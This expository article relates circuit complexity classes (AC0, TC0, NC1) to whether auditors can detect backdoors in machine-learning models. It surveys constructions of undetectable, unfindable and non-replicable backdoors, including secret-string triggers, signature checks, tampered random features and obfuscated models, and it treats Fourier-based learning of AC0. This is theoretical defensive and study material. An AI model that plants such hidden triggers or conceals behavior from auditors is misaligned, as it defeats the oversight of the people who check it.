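# Which circuit complexity classes can compute pseudorandom functions and signature checks

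## Circuit classes and the question they answer about models

Circuit complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that sorts functions by the circuits that can compute them. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in some bits and outputs one. A circuit class is the set of functions that circuits can compute within given limits on the number of gates, the number of layers and the kinds of gate. The main classes form a chain from weak to strong. Trained machine-learning models, including the transformers behind today's large language models, also compute functions. Because a model's arithmetic reduces to operations on bits, the function it computes falls somewhere in this chain.

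A model's circuit class matters to an auditor, meaning anyone checking whether the model contains hidden behavior. The usual concern is a backdoor, a planted change that alters the model's behavior only on certain inputs, called triggers. When the possible functions are simple enough, the auditor can use examples of normal behavior to predict what the model should do on a new input, and can detect a trigger when the model's output differs from the prediction. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea by proving that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then an efficient detector can flag a randomly drawn trigger when the model receives it, provided the planted change affects few enough inputs.

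A rich enough class lacks this protection, because it can contain functions whose behavior no efficient test reveals. Christiano and colleagues also showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector of this kind exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already concluded that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can be impossible to detect a backdoor in a classifier. The auditor's guarantee therefore fails somewhere between the simple classes and the rich ones, and the exact point depends on what the hidden behavior has to withstand.

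### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is usually defined as a directed graph without cycles, whose starting points are the n input bits and whose other points are gates labelled AND, OR or NOT. One gate is the output. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) gives the full definition. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and the fan-in of a gate is the number of wires that enter it. Size measures the amount of hardware, and depth measures the running time if every gate takes one clock tick. Some definitions count wires instead of gates, or don't count negations of the inputs. These choices make no difference for the classes below, because they change the size by at most a polynomial factor and the depth by at most a constant factor.

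Two functions will serve as examples throughout. Parity outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. Majority outputs 1 when more than half of the input bits are 1. On the input 101, parity is 0 and majority is 1.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so computing a function on strings of every length takes a circuit family, with one circuit for each input length n. A family has polynomial size if, for some fixed k, the circuit for length n has at most n^k gates once n is large. It has constant depth if a single bound on depth holds for all n. *Topology inside NC^1* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) calls a family uniform if an efficient algorithm can construct the circuit for any given n. A nonuniform family may use any circuit at each length, including one that nobody knows how to find. Impossibility proofs for nonuniform families are stronger because they also cover any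 circuit that training might happen to find.

### The classes, from weakest to strongest

NC0 is the class of functions computed by constant-depth circuits whose gates have at most two inputs. Each output bit of a depth-d circuit depends on at most 2^d input bits, so at depth 5 it can depend on at most 32 bits of a 1,000-bit input. NC0 circuits therefore cannot compute even the OR of all the input bits.

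AC0 lifts the limit on fan-in. It consists of the functions with polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. For example, the OR of 1,000 bits takes one gate. Every function has a depth-2 circuit if size is unlimited, because it can be written as a CNF, which is an AND of clauses, each an OR of variables or their negations. Ajtai and, independently, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that parity is not in AC0. Håstad later proved that depth-d circuits for parity on n bits need 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates, where c is a positive constant, and circuits of about that size exist.

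The same lower bound holds for majority, and Li and Zhong (2026) report in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* that a 2026 construction shows it is tight for majority too. For decades nobody could prove an asymptotically stronger bound against AC0 for any explicit function, until several papers did so in 2026. The one by Li and Zhong replaces the n in Håstad's exponent with n log n for three explicit functions. The small gain suggests how hard such proofs are, even for a weak class.

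AC0[p] adds gates that count their inputs modulo a prime p. When p = 2, the new gate computes parity, so parity is in AC0[2]. Razborov and Smolensky proved that AC0[p] circuits cannot count modulo any other prime, so parity is not in AC0[3]. Majority is not in AC0[p] for any prime p.

TC0 consists of the functions with polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits that may also use majority gates. A majority gate can test for any threshold if some of its inputs are constants. For example, with 1,000 real inputs, 998 constant 1s and 3 constant 0s, it outputs 1 exactly when at least 3 of the real inputs are 1. Two more layers compute parity. For each odd number k, an AND gate combines "at least k" with the negation of "at least k + 1", and an OR gate joins the results. For 1,000 bits, this takes 1,000 majority gates, 500 AND gates and one OR gate. The same method computes any other function that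 depends only on the number of 1s, including counting modulo p, so TC0 contains every AC0[p]. TC0 also contains multiplication and sorting numbers.

NC1 circuits use two-input gates again, but their depth can grow in proportion to log n, while their size stays polynomial. A tree of two-input parity gates computes the parity of 1,000 bits in ten levels, and each of those gates is a small circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. Circuits of this depth can also count, so NC1 contains all of TC0. The last class in the chain consists of every function that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can compute, which includes every function with a polynomial-time algorithm.

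| Class | Gates and depth (size polynomial) | Parity | Majority | Strictly smaller than the next class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC0 | two-input gates, constant depth | no | no | yes, proved |
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT of any fan-in, constant depth | no | no | yes, proved |
| AC0[p] | AC0 with gates that count modulo p | only for p = 2 | no | yes, proved |
| TC0 | AC0 with majority gates | yes | yes | believed, not proved |
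| NC1 | two-input gates, depth of order log n | yes | yes | believed, not proved |
| Polynomial-size circuits | two-input gates, any depth | yes | yes | (end of the chain) |

Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, include one more class in the chain, ACC0, which allows counting gates for any fixed modulus, including composites such as 6. ACC0 is strictly larger than AC0[p] for each single prime p and lies inside TC0, but nobody has proved that it is smaller than TC0. Allender and colleagues note that, for a composite modulus m, nobody knows whether nonuniform AC0[m] contains every problem solvable in exponential time, though hardly anyone expects that it does.

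The separation between TC0 and NC1 is also unproven. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes it as widely believed but a fundamental open problem, and the paper's hardness result for transformers depends on a gap between constant and logarithmic depth. Known lower bounds are even weaker for circuits without a depth limit. Shannon showed in 1949 by a counting argument that almost all functions on n bits need about 2^n/n gates, which is roughly 10^298 for n = 1,000. But the best published lower bound for an explicit function in NP (the problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check) is about 3.1 gates per input bit, and Li and Zhong mention a preprint that reports 3.5.

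### Growth rates

Four terms describe the running times and sizes in results about these classes. Polynomial growth is n^c and quasi-polynomial growth is 2^((log n)^c), where c is a positive constant. Subexponential growth here means 2^(n^ε) for some ε between 0 and 1, and exponential growth means 2^(cn), again for a positive constant c. The table gives values for n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2.

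| Growth | Example | Value at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n^2 | 1 million |
| Polynomial | n^3 | 1 billion |
| Quasi-polynomial | 2^((log n)^2) | 8 × 10^29 |
| Quasi-polynomial | 2^((log n)^3) | 9 × 10^297 |
| Subexponential | 2^(n^(1/2)) | 3.3 billion |
| Subexponential | 2^(n^(2/3)) | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Exponential | 2^n | 1.1 × 10^301 |

The names rank growth rates for very large n, and that ranking does not yet hold at n = 1,000. There, the subexponential 2^(n^(1/2)) is far below both quasi-polynomial entries. It catches up with 2^((log n)^2) only at n = 65,536, where both equal 2^256. A quasi-polynomial algorithm that took 8 × 10^29 steps would run for about 25,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second. A quasi-polynomial time bound therefore describes how the work grows, but whether an auditor could do that work depends on the exponent.

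Usage also varies between authors. Xu calls Håstad's bound for parity exponential, although its exponent is only a root of n at any depth above 2. Oliveira and Santhanam call a class learnable in subexponential time if 2^(n^ε) steps suffice for every positive ε. "Efficient", without further qualification, means polynomial time.

### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor with random examples receives randomly drawn inputs paired with the model's outputs on them. An auditor with chosen queries picks the inputs. Learning theorists call these membership queries, and security researchers call this black-box access. An auditor with the full description, or white-box access, has the entire circuit or, for a model, the architecture and all the weights.

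An example in Servedio (2025), *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, shows how much choosing the inputs can help. Suppose a function of 1,000 bits depends on only k of them. If an auditor sees only random examples from an arbitrary distribution, no known method is much better than trying every set of k variables. There are about 166 million such sets for k = 3 and about 2.6 × 10^23 for k = 10. An auditor who can choose the inputs can use binary search instead. The auditor starts with two inputs that give different outputs, flips half of the bits in which they differ to get an input between them, and keeps that input along with whichever original gives a different output from it. Repeating this step finds one relevant variable in about ten queries, and learning the whole function takes time polynomial in 2^k and n, the number of input bits.

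Queries can miss behavior that a circuit's description reveals. An AND gate over 1,000 inputs, some of them negated, outputs 1 on exactly one string. A billion random queries will almost certainly all return 0, while anyone who has the circuit can read the string off the gate. But a full description does not always help this much. Deciding whether a given CNF ever outputs 1 is the satisfiability problem, for which no efficient algorithm is known, even though the full formula is given.

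An auditor who holds the circuit can run it to answer any query, and one who can make queries can choose inputs at random. Each kind of access therefore includes the weaker ones, except that queries do not replace examples from a distribution the auditor cannot sample. Apart from that exception, a detection method that works from random examples works for every auditor, and behavior hidden from an auditor with the full description is hidden from all of them.

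### Theorems and cryptographic assumptions

Parity is provably not in AC0, and no future algorithm can change that. Most results on what an auditor cannot do, however, depend on unproven assumptions about computation. Circuits with s wires compute at most 2^(50·s·log s) different functions, by a count in Oliveira and Santhanam, so a number of random examples roughly proportional to s log s is enough to single out a good approximation to any of them. The hard part is finding that approximation efficiently. If P equalled NP, so that every problem with efficiently checkable solutions were also efficiently solvable, then, as Servedio explains, an efficient algorithm could find a small circuit that agrees with all the examples. A proof that no efficient learner exists for polynomial-size circuits would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done.

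Researchers instead assume that specific problems are hard. A cryptographic assumption is the claim that every efficient algorithm fails on nearly all randomly drawn instances of such a problem, commonly factoring the product of two large random primes. Researchers measure the attacker's work against the security parameter, usually the length of a key or of the primes. A cryptographic assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would guarantee only that hard instances exist, not that a random key produces one. Naor and Reingold, for example, proved that if factoring certain products of two primes is hard enough, then circuits of majority gates with depth 5 can compute pseudorandom functions (keyed functions that look random to anyone without the key), and no efficient algorithm can learn those circuits. Equivalently, an efficient learner for them would yield an efficient way to factor those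 products, so the evidence against such a learner is as good as the evidence that factoring them is hard.

The quality of that evidence varies by assumption. Servedio recounts that in 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz proposed that no efficient algorithm can recognize certain random systems of constraints as unsatisfiable. From this they derived that even very small formulas, ORs of a slowly growing number of ANDs, are hard to learn. Allen and colleagues soon found an efficient algorithm for the supposedly hard problem. The derivation was still correct, but it was no longer evidence that these formulas are hard to learn. Later work proved part of the result, for somewhat larger formulas, from a weaker and more standard assumption.

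## What it means for behavior to be hidden

A model has hidden behavior when its outputs differ from a clean model's and an auditor cannot tell that they differ, or cannot tell where. The differences may fall on ordinary inputs, in a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can predict, or only on triggers, which almost never occur unless someone makes one on purpose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate both with a tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model from a dishonest vendor. The vendor can build in a secret list of people whose filings the model always passes, so the differences fall on ordinary filings. The vendor can also sell a tax-evasion service, in which any fraudulent filing passes after a small change that only the vendor can work out, such as a particular way of abbreviating the street address.

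### Errors scattered by a key

A simple example of the first kind is a model that errs on 1% of its inputs. The trainer picks a secret key K and a pseudorandom function F_K whose outputs are integers from 0 to 999,999. The model answers an input x correctly if F_K(x) is at least 10,000 and incorrectly otherwise. It always gives the same answer to the same input, and to anyone without K, the inputs it gets wrong look as if they were chosen at random, each with a 1% chance.

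The key hides which inputs cause errors, but not how often errors occur. If the error rate is 1%, an auditor who knows the right answers for fresh random inputs will see at least one error with probability 63% after 100 inputs and 99.996% after 1,000. But the auditor cannot predict which input will fail next, or show that the errors are deliberate rather than ordinary noise.

A user can sometimes remove such errors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a program that adds and subtracts modulo N but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u, then uses the program to compute x + u and y − u and add the two results. All three calls are correct at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right. The method relies on a special property of addition, which lets the user replace one sum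 with several random ones.

*Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2021) studies a far more extreme case. Its model is right on every training example. On new inputs, the model is either always right or right only half the time, and the two cases are equally likely. Under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient auditor who has the training data and the model's full code can tell with accuracy above 2/3 which case holds. Fresh labelled data would immediately reveal the answer, so the result applies only where the auditor can recognize a valid input but cannot generate new ones. The paper also proves a weaker version without unproven assumptions. For every constant c, a trainer with a larger polynomial amount of time can fool any auditor limited to about n^c steps, at infinitely many input lengths n.

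### A secret string and the query bound

An example of the second kind is a model with 1,000-bit inputs that behaves exactly like a clean one unless the first 128 bits match a secret string s, which the trainer drew at random. If they match, the model flips its answer. A single AND gate can detect the match by taking those 128 bits as inputs, with each bit negated where s has a 0, and a few more gates flip the answer.

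Suppose that s has k bits and an auditor makes q queries. Until a query contains s, every answer is the one the clean model would give, so the auditor learns only that the strings tried so far are wrong. The auditor therefore does no better by adapting queries to earlier answers than by choosing them all in advance. Each query tests one of the 2^k strings, so the probability of testing s is at most q/2^k. This bound holds however much the auditor computes between queries, and it needs no cryptographic assumption.

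With k = 128 and 2^50 queries, the probability is at most 2^(−78), or about 3 × 10^(−24). At a billion queries a second, these queries would take 13 days. A 50% chance of success would require 2^127 queries. If the model reacts to the string anywhere in the input, each query can test up to 873 strings, because a 1,000-bit input contains 873 stretches of 128 bits. The bound then rises to about 3 × 10^(−21), and the circuit needs 873 AND gates and an OR gate.

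*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* begins with a similar device, a checksum. The checksum divides the input coordinates into k blocks, and an input is a trigger if the parity of the signs in each block matches the corresponding bit of a secret k-bit vector. For a randomly chosen vector, any given input is a trigger with probability 2^(−k), so the same query bound applies. Someone who knows the vector can turn any input into a trigger by changing the sign of at most one coordinate per block. Checking for the secret string takes only one AND gate, but the checksum requires parities of long blocks, which AC0 cannot compute.

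### The formal definitions

The definitions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* start from an honest training algorithm, Train, which draws examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h with outputs −1 and 1. A backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor draws examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk.
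- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a fixed distance γ of x such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

In the secret-string example, the key is s, and Activate writes s over the first 128 bits of the input. This flips the output if the clean model ignores those bits. The definition so far does not require secrecy, which comes from further conditions.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every data distribution and every efficient algorithm A that can query the model,

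|Pr[A^h = 1] − Pr[A^h̃ = 1]| is negligible.

Here A^h means that A can query h, and an output of 1 can be read as "backdoored". Negligible means smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, once the security parameter n is large enough. White-box undetectability is the same condition for algorithms with white-box access, and it implies black-box undetectability. A backdoor triggered by a secret random string of n bits is black-box undetectable, since an algorithm that makes q queries finds the string with probability at most q/2^n, which is negligible when q is polynomial in n.

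Both conditions depend on the choice of Train. If Train returns perfectly accurate models, an auditor can detect the model that errs on 1% of inputs with a few hundred queries whose answers are known. If Train's own models also make scattered errors on 1% of inputs, perhaps because of noisy labels, counting errors no longer distinguishes that model from Train's. The paper also defines a weaker condition for auditors who see only averages over the data, such as overall accuracy. The model that errs on 1% of inputs shifts the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01, so it passes when the auditor tolerates a difference of that size.

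The definition of non-replicability compares an observer, who sees the backdoor in use, with an outsider, who does not. Both have h̃, but the observer can also send inputs to Activate and collect the triggers it returns. Each tries to produce two inputs within distance γ of each other that h̃ classifies differently, and the observer may not reuse a collected trigger. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer, some efficient outsider succeeds at most negligibly less often. The comparison is necessary because many clean classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that flip the output, and an observer might find one without help from the backdoor.

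Under the comparison, a backdoor counts as non-replicable even if h̃ stores the secret string openly, because the outsider can read the string and the collected triggers give the observer no advantage. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) informally defines non-replicability without the comparison, requiring that no efficient algorithm can turn a collection of triggers into a new one. An openly stored password fails this definition, and the paper uses one as its example of a backdoor that is easy to see in the code and easy to reuse.

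### Unfindable triggers

A fourth condition, unfindable triggers, holds if no efficient algorithm that receives the full description of h̃, but not the key, can produce an input on which h̃ differs from the clean model, except with negligible probability. The first three conditions do not directly rule out extracting a trigger from the model's description.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) formalize a version of this for backdoors that make different inputs produce similar outputs. The key holder can take any input and find a second one whose output is within distance δ₀ of the first one's. No efficient algorithm that has all the weights but not the key can find even one pair of distinct inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other. The paper calls δ₁/δ₀ the strength of the backdoor and counts a backdoor as meaningful only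 if its strength exceeds 1, so that the key gives its holder an ability that nobody else has.

Backdoors that come from ordinary training need not be hidden in this sense. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for reading a fine-tuned language model's trigger phrase from its weights, without running that model. The method often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of 49,152.

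### How the properties come apart

If a model stores the secret string s openly, an auditor can't feasibly find it by querying the model but can find it by reading the model's description. To hide s from readers too, the model can store f(s) instead, where f is a one-way function (easy to compute, but infeasible to invert on a random input), and compare it with f applied to the first 128 bits of the input. Login systems protect passwords in the same way. An auditor who reads the description can still see the suspicious comparison, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable. Anyone who sees one trigger can also copy its first 128 bits into other inputs to activate the backdoor.

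A signature check fixes the copying problem, because a signature on one message does not help anyone sign another. With the signature backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, even an observer who has collected many triggers cannot find a new one, but the backdoor is not designed to hide the check itself.

The same paper's second construction has nearly the opposite strengths. It uses random Fourier features, a method in which the network's first layer consists of random weights. The trainer runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under a standard assumption about lattice problems, no efficient auditor can tell the resulting weights from clean ones. But Activate adds the key to the input, so anyone who sees an input x and its triggered version x′ can recover the key by subtraction. Bogdanov and colleagues add that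 an attacker can efficiently outperform this backdoor without any key, and they credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

White-box undetectability does not by itself give a backdoor's owner any special power, because clean models may have adversarial examples too. Anyone can check whether two inputs are close and receive different answers, so an efficient algorithm that found such pairs in backdoored models but not in clean ones would be a test for the backdoor. White-box undetectability rules out such tests, so the algorithm must succeed about equally often on clean models. If clean models have no adversarial examples, then nobody but the owner can efficiently find the triggers.

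Bogdanov and colleagues combine unfindable triggers with a different kind of undetectability. In their networks, the first layer is a random matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The trainer draws a secret vector z with entries of ±1, then draws matrix rows that are almost perpendicular to z, so adding z to any input barely changes the output. Finding another such vector is as hard as certain lattice problems, and the strength of the backdoor grows roughly like 2^(n/m). Even an auditor with unlimited time can tell the backdoored weights from clean ones with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. An efficient test, which sums the squares of the matrix entries, achieves an advantage of that order. With n/m = 10,000 this is around 1%, which is small but not cryptographically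 negligible, so the backdoor does not meet the 2022 definition of white-box undetectability, although that definition does not cover auditors with unlimited time. The backdoor is also replicable, since anyone who has both an input x and its triggered version x + z can subtract x to recover z.

Kalavasis and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability and non-replicability together, which the 2022 paper had left as an open problem. They assume that every model, honest or not, goes through indistinguishability obfuscation before release. This procedure rewrites programs so that, if two programs have the same length, running time and outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the procedure is far from practical and that it makes the honest models unnatural too.

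A backdoored model and a clean one give different outputs on triggers, so the guarantee does not cover them directly. Moitra and colleagues outline an argument that extends it to programs that differ only on inputs containing one particular signature. Suppose an auditor could tell apart the obfuscated versions of two such programs, A and B. A forger could then write a third program that, on inputs with a valid signature, behaves like A if the signature's first bit is 1 and like B if it is 0. Only one valid signature exists, so the third program has the same outputs as either A or B, and the auditor's verdict would reveal the first bit. Repeating this for each bit would yield the whole signature, which is supposed to be infeasible.

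The table compares these examples. Its last column uses the absolute version of non-replicability.

| Example | Black-box undetectable | White-box undetectable | Triggers unfindable | Unfindable after seeing others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String stored openly | yes | no | no | no |
| String stored as f(s) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Signature check | yes | no guarantee | yes | yes |
| Random Fourier features | yes | yes | no | no |
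| Random first layer with secret z | nearly | nearly | yes | no |
| Obfuscated models | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Which properties separate the circuit classes

One AND gate is enough to hide behavior from queries, so every class from AC0 upward can do it and only NC0 cannot. Two NC0 circuits of depth d together depend on at most 2^(d+1) input bits, so if they differ at all, they differ on at least a fraction 2^(−2^(d+1)) of inputs. This fraction doesn't shrink as inputs grow longer, so a fixed number of random queries will probably find a difference. The limit on NC0 is weak in practice, because at depth 5 the number of queries is already around 2^64.

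Learning the model's function does not reveal a rare trigger. Christiano and colleagues discuss functions that output 1 on a single secret input and 0 everywhere else. On uniformly random inputs, a predictor that always guesses 0 is almost always correct, but it does not help find the secret input. Learning becomes useful against triggers once a defender has the suspicious input.

The circuit class matters more for the harder properties. Hiding scattered errors requires a class that can compute patterns no efficient learner can predict. Hiding a trigger requires a class that can compute a check whose accepting inputs (those on which it outputs 1) are hard to find by examining the circuit. A single AND gate fails because anyone can read its accepting input from its wires. White-box undetectability requires still more, since the auditor must not notice that the check is there.

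| What the model hides | Question that decides it | What the auditor can do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern of errors on ordinary inputs | Can an efficient algorithm learn the class? | Predict which inputs will go wrong |
| A rare trigger, from an auditor with the description | Can an efficient algorithm find accepting inputs from a description? | Produce a trigger without the key |
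| The existence of a backdoor, from an auditor with the description | Can an efficient algorithm tell backdoored and clean descriptions apart? | Reject the backdoored model, even without finding a trigger |

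## Why AC0 functions can be learned from random examples

Constant-depth circuits cannot compute parity, and the same limitation makes the functions they do compute learnable. An AC0 function has almost no correlation with the parity of any large set of its input bits, so an auditor can predict its output on nearly all random inputs by measuring its correlations with the parities of small sets. *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (Linial, Mansour and Nisan, 1993; first presented in 1989) proves this and gives a learning algorithm. If a model's pattern of errors is an AC0 function and the inputs are uniformly random, the algorithm learns the pattern in quasi-polynomial time.

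### The Fourier expansion

The Fourier expansion writes a Boolean function as a weighted sum of parities. Let the number 1 stand for false and −1 for true. The parity of a set S of bits is then the product of their values, because the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are true. Every function f that takes n such bits to 1 or −1 has a unique expansion

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets S of variables, χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S, and the number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. For the AND of two bits, the expansion is

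AND(x₁, x₂) = 1/2 + (1/2)x₁ + (1/2)x₂ − (1/2)x₁x₂.

If both bits are true, the right-hand side is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1, which stands for true. The other three inputs all give 1.

Each coefficient equals the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with the parity of S, minus the fraction on which it disagrees. AND agrees with x₁ on three of the four inputs, so the coefficient of x₁ is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. It agrees with x₁x₂ on only one input, so that coefficient is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. The degree of a coefficient is the number of variables in S, so a degree-k coefficient measures how well the parity of k particular bits predicts f.

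Parseval's identity states that the squared coefficients of a Boolean function add up to 1. For the two-bit AND, each of the four squared coefficients is 1/4. The weight of a group of coefficients is the sum of their squares, so AND has weight 1/4 at degree 0, 1/2 at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 2. Parity of 1,000 bits has all its weight on one coefficient of degree 1,000. A random function spreads its weight almost evenly over all 2^n coefficients, most of which have degree close to n/2.

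### The theorem and its proof

Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that AC0 functions have very little weight at high degrees. If a circuit of depth d with M gates computes f, then for every k,

Σ f̂(S)² over all S with more than k variables ≤ 2M · 2^(−k^(1/d)/20).

For polynomial size and fixed depth, the bound becomes small once k exceeds a constant times (log n)^d. Theorists call this property Fourier concentration.

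The proof starts with a random restriction, which fixes most of the input variables at random. Each variable stays free with probability p, independently of the others, and is otherwise set to true or false with equal probability. The circuit then computes a function of the free variables alone. Gates with many inputs usually become constant. For example, an AND gate outputs false if any of its inputs is set to false, whatever values the free variables take. With p = 1/10, each input avoids being set to false with probability 0.55, so all 40 inputs of a 40-input AND gate avoid it with probability about 4 × 10^(−11).

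Håstad's switching lemma deals with the small gates. It applies to a CNF whose clauses each have at most w literals (variables or negated variables), under a random restriction that leaves each variable unset with probability p. With probability at least 1 − (5pw)^r, the restricted CNF can be rewritten as a DNF, which is an OR of ANDs called terms, with at most r literals per term and no two terms true at once. This bound does not depend on the number of clauses.

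A common version of the lemma, stated in Rossman (2017), gives a decision tree instead. A decision tree computes a function by reading one variable at a time, and each value determines which variable it reads next. Its depth is the largest number of variables it reads on any input. After the restriction, the probability that the function needs a tree of depth r or more is at most (C·p·w)^r for some constant C.

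The next step applies the lemma layer by layer. In a circuit with alternating layers of AND and OR gates, the bottom two layers form many small CNFs or DNFs. Switching turns a CNF into a DNF, whose OR gate feeds into an OR gate in the layer above. These two layers of OR gates merge, and the depth falls by one. Linial and colleagues first keep each variable free with probability 1/10, which reduces the bottom gates to at most r inputs. They then apply d − 1 more restrictions with p = 1/(10r), each of which fails at a given gate with probability at most 2^(−r). *Learning Bounded-Depth Circuits* (Trevisan, 2004) presents the same argument with decision trees and ends with a single tree of depth about r. Each gate adds 2^(−r) to the failure probability only once, so the whole collapse fails with probability at most M · 2^(−r).

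For example, a depth-3 circuit might have 2^20 gates (about a million) and a billion inputs, with r = 40. The restrictions leave one variable in 1.6 million (10 × 400 × 400) free, so about 625 remain. A decision tree of depth about 40 can then compute the function of those variables, except with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

A decision tree of depth r has no nonzero Fourier coefficients above degree r. Each path through the tree reads at most r variables, so if a set S has more than r variables, every path misses at least one of them. Flipping that variable changes the parity of S but not the tree's answer. The answer therefore agrees with the parity on exactly half of the inputs, which makes the coefficient of S zero.

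The last step applies this conclusion to the original circuit. A restriction fixes most of the variables in each term of the expansion, so a term with k variables keeps about pk of them. If f had much weight above degree k, its restricted versions would on average have much weight above degree pk/2. Linial and colleagues prove that, as long as pk is at least 8, the weight above degree k is at most twice the probability that the restricted function has degree above pk/2. In the example, pk/2 = 40 gives k = 128 million, so at most two millionths of the weight lies on terms with more than 128 million variables. Choosing p and r to suit k gives the theorem.

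The example also shows how large the constants are. A function with fewer than 128 million inputs has no terms with more than 128 million variables, so a limit on such terms is useful only for extremely long inputs.

### Sharper bounds

Later authors reduced the number of degrees that matter. Boppana lowered the cutoff from about (log n)^d to about (log n)^(d−1) when the ignored weight may be a fixed constant, and Håstad improved the bound for smaller weights in 2001. Tal (2017), in *Tight Bounds on the Fourier Spectrum of AC0*, proved that the weight at degree k and above is at most

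2 · 2^(−k/(C·log M)^(d−1)),

where C is a constant, and this is the best possible up to the value of such constants. The table gives the degree above which each bound leaves weight of at most ε, for depth 3 and M = 2^30, with all suppressed constants taken as 1.

| Bound | Degree needed | ε = 2^(−10) | ε = 2^(−100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linial and colleagues | (log(M/ε))^d | 64,000 | 2,197,000 |
| Håstad, 2001 | the larger of (log M)^(d−1) · log(1/ε) and log M · (log(1/ε))^(d−1) | 9,000 | 300,000 |
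| Tal | (log M)^(d−1) · log(1/ε) | 9,000 | 90,000 |

The older proof made each restriction severe enough that switching almost never failed, so higher accuracy multiplied the degree by an extra factor at every layer. Tal builds on a 2014 method of Håstad's in which the fraction of variables left free depends only on M. Some switching steps then fail, and the method repairs them by assigning values to a few more variables, which add to the degree instead of multiplying it.

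The restriction argument also proves that parity is not in AC0. In Tal's account, a depth-d circuit with M gates becomes constant with high probability if only about one variable in (log M)^(d−1) stays free, ignoring constants. Parity stays non-constant as long as any variable is free, so a circuit can compute it only if (log M)^(d−1) is at least about n, which rules out small circuits. Linial and colleagues say one of the key ideas behind their work is that a proof of what circuits cannot do leads to an algorithm that learns them.

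### The learning algorithm and its cost

If nearly all the weight lies at low degree, estimating the low-degree coefficients is enough to predict the function. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a cutoff degree k, and collect random inputs together with the function's output on each.
2. For each set S of at most k variables, estimate f̂(S) by averaging f(x) · χ_S(x) over the examples.
3. To predict the output on a new input x, compute g(x), the sum of the estimated coefficients times χ_S(x), and answer with its sign.

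Whenever the sign of g(x) is wrong, g(x) differs from f(x) by at least 1, so the error rate is at most the average of (f(x) − g(x))². By Parseval's identity, that average equals the sum of the squared differences between the Fourier coefficients of f and g. Part of the sum is f's weight above degree k, which the algorithm ignores, and the rest comes from estimation errors. If each part is at most ε/2, the predictions are wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

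For n = 100 and k = 3, the algorithm estimates 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 coefficients, out of about 1.3 × 10^30 in the full expansion. It can use the same examples for all of them. Linial and colleagues' paper gives the number of examples as 4 · (2n^k/ε) · ln(2n^k/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1.5 billion. The guarantee also requires the function to have at most 5% of its weight above degree 3. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) covers a later algorithm by Eskenazis and Ivanisvili that changes the method only slightly but needs fewer examples.

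The cost climbs quickly with the cutoff. At degree 10, there are already 19 trillion coefficients for n = 100. To find the cutoff that the theorem requires, set the bound 2M · 2^(−k^(1/d)/20) equal to ε/2. This gives

k = (20 · log(4M/ε))^d.

If M is polynomial in n and ε is fixed, k is at most a constant times (log n)^d. There are roughly n^k = 2^(k·log n) sets of at most k variables, so the running time is quasi-polynomial, at most 2^(c·(log n)^(d+1)) for some constant c. Tal's bound lowers the exponent of log n from d + 1 to d. Kharitonov proved that no algorithm can do much better, assuming that factoring is hard enough.

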